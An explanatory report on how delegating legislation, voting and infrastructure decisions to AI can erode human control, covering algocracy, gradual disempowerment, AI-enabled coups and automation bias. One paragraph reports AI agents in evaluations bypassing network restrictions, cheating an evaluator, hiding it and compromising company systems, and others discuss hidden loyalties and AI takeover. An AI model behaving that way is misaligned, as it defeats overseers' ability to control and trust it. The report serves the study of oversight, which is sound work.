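# Loss of human control over legislation, voting and critical infrastructure as AI takes over decisions

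## What human control of a decision means

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) and government, loss of human control means that people keep the legal right to make a public decision, but software determines the outcome in practice. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as already helping governments to allocate resources and as increasingly informing courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems, though this is a general observation rather than a measurement. Much of the concern is about officials who sign whatever a program puts in front of them, rather than about machines that rebel. These officials still formally approve each decision, but their signatures no longer show that they have judged it themselves.

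### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, whoever determines its content in practice. Effective control is the practical ability to understand a decision, change it and reverse it. The two usually go together, but a person can have formal authority without effective control. The captains of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had full legal command of them. But as Shneiderman (2020) recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the designers were convinced that one of the aircraft's automatic flight systems could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override.

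Control of a decision starts with understanding it, because a person who cannot see what a decision rests on has no grounds for changing it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, offers a usable test of whether approval is substantive: the person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and override the recommendation. Without those powers, approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may take the blame for an outcome she could not have changed.

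A person has changed a decision only if their correction changes the outcome. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of a diagnostic tool. If a physician disputes the tool's conclusion, the tool must let her modify the result, and her version must take effect.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control as identifiable people's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it while intervention can still alter the outcome. Control over a decision that nobody can undo must therefore exist beforehand. They also require that these people answer for failing to step in when they should have.

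*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence could make a court fail at its job even though each judge keeps full control over the rulings she writes. Chin and colleagues conclude that one must always ask who is in control, and at what level. An agency's director, for instance, may control a great deal through the rules she sets for its software while the officers under her control nothing.

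### The levels of delegation

Delegation means handing a decision, or part of one, to an AI system. Suppose a metal-plating workshop asks a regional environment agency for a permit to release treated wastewater into a river. The agency could give its AI system any of five jobs.

| Level of delegation | What the AI system does | What the permit officer does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
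| Advice | Finds similar permits and estimates the metal load in the river | Weighs the estimate and writes the decision | No permit |
| Drafting | Writes the whole decision, with limits and reasons | Edits the text and signs it | No permit |
| Action after approval | Chooses an outcome and prepares the permit for release | Approves or rejects | No permit |
| Action subject to veto | Issues the permit after five days unless someone objects | Watches a list of pending cases | The workshop gets its permit |
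| Action without review | Issues the permit at once | Has no part in the case | The workshop gets its permit |

The last column shows where the default changes from not acting to acting. Under advice, drafting and action after approval, the system cannot act until a person approves, so a human is "in the loop". Under a veto, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the human is "on the loop".

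Effective control declines unevenly across the rows. The officer may lose much of it as early as drafting, because she now starts from a finished text and may never have the doubts that would have come to her while writing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, also weakens her control, as does a heavy workload. An officer with 400 drafts to sign in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and at that pace it makes little difference whether the agency's procedures put her in the loop or on it.

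At any of the five levels, the agency can revoke the permit a month later, but it cannot easily remove the metals from the riverbed. A veto period that ends before the first discharge is therefore worth much more than a right of appeal a year afterwards.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces ladders of this kind to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little or no approval along the way. It ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The label "approver" can mislead, because a user in that role is asked to approve actions only in specified risky situations. An agency could adopt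 that level and still issue most permits without anyone reviewing them.

Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended. If they are right, better AI does not by itself require an agency to move down the table. Someone still has to decide to do so, though cost and competition may push them toward it.

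Shneiderman objects to ladders because they suggest that every gain in automation must reduce human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions. A surgical robot automates a great deal and gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. An airbag is fully automatic and leaves no time for human control, which is acceptable because engineers understand the task well and test the device exhaustively. The objection is sound and applies to permits too, since software that shows the officer which existing discharges downstream would conflict with the new one increases both automation and the officer's understanding. The five levels describe who has to act before something happens, but not how much that person knows.

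### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher named the political form of this worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). An algocracy is a system of governance in which computer algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, which structures and constrains what people can contribute. Danaher means the word to be neutral, unlike "bureaucracy", which is often pejorative, and he expressly sets aside the scenario in which machines seize power.

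Danaher's argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make a decision procedure legitimate, and some people know better than others how to reach them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because he holds that citizens must be able to understand the reasons for the power that others exercise over them. Danaher applies this reasoning to algorithms instead of experts. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on systems that govern by algorithm threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He distinguishes this concern from the more familiar complaint that such systems secretly collect personal data.

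His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. The method is efficient, and everyone knows its purpose. But no worker can find anything without the software, so the staff could hardly take over the job again on short notice, even if they had the authority to.

Danaher thinks legitimacy requires citizens to understand more than a system's general rationale, though they need not master its code. Residents downstream of the plating workshop would need to be able to scrutinise and dispute the factors that made this applicant low-risk. An assurance that the system favours low-risk applicants would not be enough.

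Danaher grants that it may be possible in principle to build systems that people can understand, but he names three obstacles: trade secrets and government secrecy, machine-learning methods whose outputs even their programmers struggle to explain, and the layering of new algorithms on top of many others. He wrote before language models could produce fluent explanations on demand. Those explanations may help less than they seem to, since Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that failure in these systems often takes the form of fluent output that conceals drift.

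*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) is more hopeful. Legislatures already delegate to expert agencies and struggle to oversee them. If the law required AI systems to give reasons, follow set procedures and respond to public comments, and if researchers could inspect the systems' reasoning, the public might have a fuller guarantee of legitimacy than human agencies provide. This argument depends heavily on researchers being able to inspect that reasoning. Still, the comparison with human agencies is fair, and Danaher accepts part of it. He says nobody should cherish the existing deference to experts, and he expects data mining to widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

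He also concedes that algocratic systems bring real benefits. Algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed revenue office would miss, and careful design might remove some of the bias in human judgment. But he doubts that human review lets a society keep these benefits while removing the threat. Some systems are too complex to interpret, so a reviewer cannot check how they reach their decisions. Only specialists can interpret the rest, and citizens and courts must take their word for it.

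*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) later challenged this argument. It holds that opacity undermines legitimacy only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of the obligations that rulers owe. It adds that algorithms do not seem to bear those obligations in the relevant sense, so the case against algocracy needs some other ground. This dispute is about the right to rule, whereas effective control is a question of fact, so even a legitimate system could produce decisions that nobody can understand or reverse.

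### Three routes to lost control

People can lose control if they gradually delegate decisions to AI, if a few people use AI to seize power, or if AI systems act against their instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws similar distinctions and points out that such pathways can have different causes and safeguards.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe control as something that organisations give away, one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to say no. When this happens across a whole society, it is called gradual disempowerment, meaning the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any coordinated seizure of power. Each replacement may be sensible on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegation does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights, the option of replacing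 the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. One has to check case by case whether people could still use any of these.

In a seizure of power, the software works exactly as the people controlling it intend. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) draws on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the formal right to give an order and the probability that anyone will obey it. Human staff have always left a gap between the two. A minister who wants river permits for her friends must persuade or bully the officers, some of whom will refuse, stall or talk to a newspaper. An AI agent has no such tendency, which in the framework's argument makes it a perfect instrument for whoever controls its configuration. The minister would then need only one compliant engineer. Humans would still control the decision, but very few of them, and a stop button would not protect everyone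 else if those few people held it. This is reasoning about what AI agents would make possible, not a record of something that has happened.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established, describe a recent incident in which AI systems acted against instructions. Between May and July 2026, agents in internal training and cybersecurity evaluations at the AI developer OpenAI bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The incident is poor evidence about permit offices or parliaments because it took place in evaluations at a developer, but it does show that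 a technically expert organisation can see warning signs and not understand them for weeks.

The routes to losing control are distinct but connected. When an agency lets an AI system act without review, it also removes the officers who might have refused a corrupt order or noticed the system doing something nobody had asked for.

### Why law-making, voting and infrastructure belong together

A wrong permit harms one stretch of river, but in legislation, voting and critical infrastructure, a great many people depend on a single decision and cannot opt out of it. A statute binds a whole population, an election count settles who governs it, and a control room may keep the power on for millions of households. This report covers the three together for that reason, but they differ in ways that determine what kind of control is feasible.

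The most obvious difference is speed. A bill usually takes weeks or months, which leaves time to read it, and counting votes takes hours or days. Protective equipment in a power plant or on a grid must often act before a person could respond. Shneiderman similarly distinguishes decisions that leave time to consult colleagues and question a recommendation from life-critical systems that need rapid action with possibly irreversible effects.

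A parliament can reverse a bad law by repealing it, but it cannot undo everything that people did or suffered under that law. Officials can recount an election as long as reliable ballots exist, but a recount is much less effective once the wrong winner has taken office and begun to appoint people. Nobody can undo a blackout, and damage to a reactor may be permanent.

Today, the faster a decision must be made, the more automated it tends to be. Legislators still cast the votes that make law, and AI is used mainly for advice and drafting. Machines count ballots in many places, but officials certify the result. Physical plant is the most automated, but most of that automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance and can read. A reactor protection system, for example, shuts a reactor down without human approval when set limits are passed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC),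 in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027, distinguishes automation from autonomy, in which training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The plan's scale for AI in nuclear plants ranges from no AI, through recommendations that a person vets and carries out, to operation with no human intervention, and the plan notes that higher levels may call for greater scrutiny. In September 2026, the NRC was still holding a public workshop on the regulatory and technical questions that AI raises across the nuclear sector.

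## Why states might come to depend less on their citizens

An official who hands a decision to software usually has a good local reason, such as a backlog or a tight budget. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if most of a society does the same, its government could stop needing citizens' work, taxes or cooperation, and would then have much less reason to serve them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

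### The six claims

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures are fairly well aligned with human interests, meaning that they mostly produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues add that this alignment is neither automatic nor inherent, and that they are not calling these systems just. The claim is loose, since they never say how much alignment counts as "fairly". *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, supports the claim by pointing out that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived despite wars and pollution. But the argument does not depend on strong alignment, because a government that serves its people badly can still get worse.

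Kulveit and colleagues claim that people keep these systems aligned with their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying to, because nothing runs without their labour and thought. For example, shops stock what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they can do useful work. The researchers say this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

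From this they infer that if AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike, for example, is little threat to an employer who can quickly replace the strikers with AI. The argument depends mostly on this inference, and the support for it is historical and conceptual. Nobody has measured a state becoming less responsive to its people because AI replaced them.

The fourth claim is that these systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies using AI to make content more addictive. Kulveit and colleagues also claim that problems in one system spread to others, since a company with more economic power can buy more influence over policy, and favourable policy makes it richer. If the economy, culture and the state all change in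 this way, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and at the extreme they could not secure their own survival.

Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't put a number on it. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence (AGI), in a way that ends in human extinction. AGI is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. Critch placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His figure is a personal judgement, not based on data. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are.

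### What a state needs from its people

Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed things from them. A government that wants a motivated army and an educated workforce has to offer schooling and, eventually, political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed two generations later.

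Tax is the most measurable of these needs. If AI does much of the work, it will also generate much of the output and therefore much of the revenue. A finance ministry that lives on AI profits loses little when schools decline. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI, borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of gross domestic product (GDP):

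$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that determines how much the taxable labour base shrinks under taxation. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, so α is about 0.4. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP. If capital's share rose to 0.9, the ceiling would fall below 10%. Irwin and colleagues don't consider such a shift inevitable and say the evidence on mass unemployment is not yet settled.

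Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which could maintain government revenue. But it would not restore the state's dependence on its people, because a government funded this way still has no fiscal need for productive citizens. Irwin and colleagues seem aware of this problem, since they want governments to pass the tax before those governments lose their reasons to care.

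Governments also depend on their citizens to serve in the security forces. If a government does too much harm to the people it recruits from, its soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both restraints, through autonomous weapons that need few soldiers and surveillance that lets a state predict protests and stop them early. The historical part of this argument is strong, since regimes have often fallen when troops would not fire, but how far an army could do without people is a guess about future technology.

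The argument is least developed for law. People write, interpret and enforce laws today, and they use discretion at each stage. Kulveit and colleagues think it conceivable that AI will draft and interpret statutes and decide cases, and that the law could then become too complex for citizens to deal with without AI. Parliaments have begun to use AI for drafting, and a later section describes the results.

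### Why governments would delegate anyway

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even cautious governments have incentives to keep delegating decisions to AI despite the risks. A country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that gives the work to AI. Software can also process more cases than an administrator and may cost less in the long run.

The last incentive is control. Officials sometimes build private power bases, take bribes or resist orders because of conscience. AI systems do none of this, as long as someone can control them. This appeals both to honest ministers who want to end bribery and to dishonest ones who want obedience.

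Employers and workers may adjust before the technology is ready. Few people will train for years as, say, legislative drafters if they expect software to do the job by the time they qualify. The resulting shortage of drafters then gives legislatures a reason to automate drafting. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of self-reinforcing cycle in the economy, but it could also occur in government.

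80,000 Hours sketches how politicians, officials and companies might experience this. In this scenario, the first politicians and firms to adopt AI notice no loss of power. They win elections and beat competitors, so others copy them. Later, a company's share price falls after its board overrules its AI, or officials find they do not understand a public service well enough to change it successfully.

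Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) adds a reason why institutions might not stop halfway. Sahoo thinks disempowerment is driven by policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect structural risks that are not yet visible. People usually treat this tendency as a failure of attention that better management could fix. But once AGI systems allocate public resources according to what is attracting attention, human deliberation seems too slow, so institutions bypass it. Each time, the people bypassed lose practice and standing, so they become worse at deliberating and the next bypass looks more reasonable.

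Suppose a finance ministry employs an economist to look for slow-building risks in the banking system. Crises keep interrupting her work, and she leaves. After enough departures like hers, the ministry can no longer tell whether its software is missing a danger, even though nobody abolished any jobs. Sahoo argues that once expertise falls below some threshold, recovery becomes infeasible because the money needed for rebuilding is also needed for the latest emergency. The software, meanwhile, continues to operate on the values its designers gave it. Systems built around the values of 2026 could still be allocating budgets in 2050, when citizens want something else and no longer have an institution able to insist on it.

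In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity passes the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Adding procedures for contesting decisions and rules that reserve some attention for high-impact problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years. These numbers follow from the equations Sahoo chose, so they are not evidence of when this will happen. The argument also assumes that future systems will allocate resources by attention, which a legislature could forbid. The loop in which disuse leads to further delegation is more persuasive, and it could occur without AGI, in an agency using today's software.

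### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In one, relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or become richer while their share of influence shrinks. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Elections continue, and officials across the government keep their formal authority, but they lose effective control. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, and an oversight board may need more AI to check the answers.

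In absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms or cannot meet basic needs, even as the economy grows. AI-run businesses might outbid households for land and energy. A state might treat human involvement in its decisions as a security risk and remove it, or run on laws that no person can follow.

Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice than a famine or a cancelled election, because it could coincide with the best economic figures in a country's history. It is also less clearly bad. 80,000 Hours allows that a happy society run by benevolent AI might look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose one. It worries that people could hand over control by accident, in a way that few of them would endorse. On that view, a comfortable population has lost much less if it can still take control back.

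### Why the economy, culture and the state may not check one another

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a healthy government could restrain an unhealthy economy. The first is that influence between these systems works equally well for good and bad ends. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both laws and public attitudes in its favour.

However, many governments did eventually tax cigarettes heavily and ban advertising for them, and smoking fell. The check worked, but slowly, and it relied on doctors, courts and voters whom politicians could not ignore. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that these are the people who could lose their influence.

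They also argue that fixing one weakness can create another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government responds by paying everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes, which would shift leverage from citizens to the government. Similarly, a state that protects citizens from manipulative AI-made media gains more say over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct power over the state leaves it more exposed to whatever has been shaping their opinions.

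Finally, every part of society has an incentive to adopt AI. Companies want to cut costs, governments fear their rivals and individuals like their AI companions, so no part stays unaffected and able to correct the rest. This may be the weakest of the reasons, because the incentives differ greatly in strength. A court or an electoral commission does not face the competition that a trading firm does.

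### The comparison with oil states

The claim about taxes has been tested in something close to a natural experiment by what political scientists call "rentier states", countries that get most of their income from resources such as oil rather than from taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues say such states can act more independently of their citizens. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use resource money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Irwin and colleagues give Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples.

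Saudi Arabia and Oman fit fairly well with the idea that governments that don't need their citizens' taxes are less accountable to them. Oil and gas have long paid for most of what both governments do, their citizens have paid no personal income tax, and neither country has an elected parliament that can remove the government. But both were monarchies before they had oil, so oil may have helped preserve autocracy there without creating it. Venezuela fits less well, because it held competitive elections from the late 1950s into the 1990s while oil provided much of the state's income, and its democracy broke down only later.

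Norway is an exception to this pattern, as it is both one of the world's large oil and gas exporters and one of its most secure democracies. The usual explanation is that Norway had parliamentary government from 1884, long before its first big oil discovery in 1969. If this is right, it is encouraging for established democracies now adopting AI, since they too would already have working institutions when the income from AI arrived.

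Norway is an imperfect test, however, because it still taxes wages and purchases heavily. The state puts its petroleum income into a national fund and generally spends only about as much as the fund can be expected to earn. Its democracy may have survived the oil because its institutions were strong or because the state still needed taxpayers, and one country's experience is not enough to determine which. Political scientists who compare many oil producers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy and, if so, how much.

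An oil field brings in money without replacing anyone outside the oil industry, so Norway still needs its nurses, soldiers and clerks. In the AI scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the state would need fewer of all of them, which no oil state has experienced. Ownership differs too. A government owns its oil field, which cannot move abroad, whereas AI profits belong to companies that, as Irwin and colleagues note, can shift their digital assets to low-tax countries. A state that lived on those profits might come to depend on a handful of firms, which is a different danger from not depending on anyone.

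### Can voters reverse course?

The most natural objection is that people who dislike what AI has done to their government can still vote for a party that promises to undo it. Politicians who can lose office have a reason to please voters whether or not those voters pay tax, and Norway's example suggests that this reason alone can be enough to keep a government responsive.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less. A new government may find that nobody in the ministry can do the work without the software, or that reversing course means falling behind other countries. They also think that a state that needs little from its people would lose less by rolling back their rights. The disagreement is therefore about what protects elections. A country could automate a great deal and remain democratic if law and habit do most of the protecting, but if governments hold elections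 mainly because they need their citizens' cooperation, the protection weakens as that need does. The oil states provide some evidence for each view.

The objection seems right to me in the near term, to the extent that a government still has the staff and records to undo the automation. If voters decide this year to return a tax office to human control, people who remember how it ran will still work there. After twenty years of automation, those people might be gone.

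### Would well-aligned AI solve the problem?

Another argument for not worrying, listed by 80,000 Hours, is that advanced AI will help people navigate this danger if humanity avoids the others that AI poses. For example, a citizen with a capable assistant could get through a thousand-page bill in an evening and find the clause that affects her. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and one remedy they suggest is AI that advocates for people's interests.

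Aligning each AI system with its user may not be enough to preserve human control. A company's AI may faithfully help it lobby for weaker rules, while a ministry's AI helps it cut staff. Each user gets what they asked for, but the combined result is a society that few of them wanted. Good advice would not necessarily change this, because a minister whose AI warns her that everyone is delegating too much still has to compete with countries that ignore the warning.

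This reply shows only that aligned AI may fail to help. The same tools could help countries negotiate limits and check that others keep them. Much would depend on whether ordinary citizens get systems as capable as those of companies and governments.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reject the view of AI behind much of this alarm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each step has its own speed limit. They think people can and should keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call this the median outcome they expect, but don't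 give probabilities.

Their evidence on consequential decisions about people is fairly strong. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases that doctors had already begun treating.

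Adoption can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now more than two years old, but Kapoor and Narayanan still find slow effects on the labour market in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but noted that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable.

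If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will be slow, Critch's dates are far too early and governments have time to learn. But slow change would not refute gradual disempowerment, which is by definition gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more generally that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought about.

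The limits on how fast AI is adopted may also be stricter in some fields than in others. Regulation slows adoption in medicine, for example, where the US Food and Drug Administration supervises devices, but a legislator's aide who wants a chatbot to summarise a bill may need only a browser. Narayanan and Kapoor give the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, as an example of successful adaptation, because regulators responded with new curbs on trading. But regulators tend to act after a sudden event like a crash, and there may never be one when a ministry gradually loses the ability to do its job.

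Narayanan and Kapoor's position now relies heavily on competent government. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee, and that resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. In a later essay for the Knight Institute, they admit that the United States is not good at this. Decades of added veto points and procedure have weakened its ability to act, and even measures that both camps support, such as transparency requirements and audits, had not yet led to concrete federal action. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give good reasons to think that people can govern the adoption of AI, but weaker reasons to expect them to do so.

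### The rival account: a few people seize power

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could deliberately use AI to take over a state. Coups have so far required many soldiers and officials to help, or at least not to interfere, but AI could do their work instead. A head of state might deploy military systems loyal to him personally, someone at a developer might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later buys, or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves.

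In this account somebody is in control throughout, whereas in gradual disempowerment nobody ends up in control, and ministers and executives may lose their influence along with everyone else. The two accounts can also imply opposite policies. A strong central authority might restrain a race between companies to automate, but it would also give more power to anyone who seized it.

A government that automates its police to save money, with no bad intentions, could still make a later coup easier, because fewer people would be left whose refusal could stop it. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. No real case supports this argument, but it follows from the same shortage of people who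 could refuse.

The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would give some protection, since nobody can command an army through software that the army has not installed. It would protect less against a hidden loyalty, which could sit unused in a government's systems for years.

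## How human review of automated decisions fails

The usual way to keep control of an automated decision is to have a person check it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents that call for such checks, most of them laws or bills. Some forbid wholly automated decisions, a rule that an agency can satisfy by giving a person a nominal role. Others let officials overrule the software, or demand "meaningful" review without defining it. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do this job, and that most of the research suggests people cannot do it reliably.

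Human review tends to fail gradually. A reviewer who sees mostly correct outputs checks them less closely, and in time she may lose the skill to check them well. When an output looks wrong, she may not have the time or information to object, but she still takes the blame if she lets it through.

### Why reviewers check less

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants where computers ran the process and operators watched. Designers often automated a task because they thought the operator was unreliable, then relied on the same operator to notice when the automation failed. But after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

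Bainbridge also argued that operators could not properly check a computer's decisions even if they concentrated better. A computer can weigh more factors than an operator, and do it faster, so the operator cannot check each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, since the operator must then use that same judgement to decide which results to accept.

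People who review benefit claims or permits have an advantage over Bainbridge's operators, because each case comes to them and requires an action. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) considers a similar task, reviewing nuclear safety documents, which can take months. Stein accepts that extra time and several layers of review help, but expects reviewers to get used to a reliable tool and stop checking samples of the underlying evidence. An aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from regulatory review is still limited, so this is mostly inferred from medicine and aviation.

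Automation bias leads people to accept wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. The second error is easy to overlook because the reviewer has nothing to disagree with when the system raises no alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a small study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may not be as large in ordinary screening.

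### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested whether training protects people from accepting AI errors. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

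Physicians given sound chatbot recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap in how often they put the right diagnosis first was 18.3 points. Using the chatbot was optional. Sánchez points out, however, that the trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the effect without removing it.

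In an earlier experiment that Sánchez also describes, 27 radiologists with different levels of experience rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

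These experiments included far more errors than a working system would normally make, and no patient depended on the answers. They show that experts can follow bad advice, but do not measure how often this happens at work. In another study that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from a machine or a human expert. A permit officer who signs a colleague's drafts faces a similar temptation to trust them, although one colleague cannot write as many drafts as a computer.

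People not only trust algorithms too much but also overrule them in the wrong cases. Green reports that American judges often reject software's recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raises detention rates, and that they tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. A high override rate therefore does not prove that review is working, although some guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign of real human involvement. An agency would also need to know whether the overrides improved its decisions.

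### The loss of skill

Deskilling occurs when people lose physical or mental skills because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. When she takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades without use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice.

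The best-known recent measurement comes from Poland. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera, at four centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

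A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before AI and 30.0% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

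The two studies counted different kinds of growth, so they are not perfectly comparable. In Poland, exposure to AI was associated with about 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma, after adjustment. The Norwegian results for all doctors combined are consistent with a fall of up to about 18% in the odds of detection, but not with a fall of 31%. Rapid deskilling is therefore possible but not established, even in the field with the most direct evidence.

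Neither study could test Bainbridge's longer-term worry. She observed that the first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. In a benefits office, later reviewers would have learned the job from the software's decisions.

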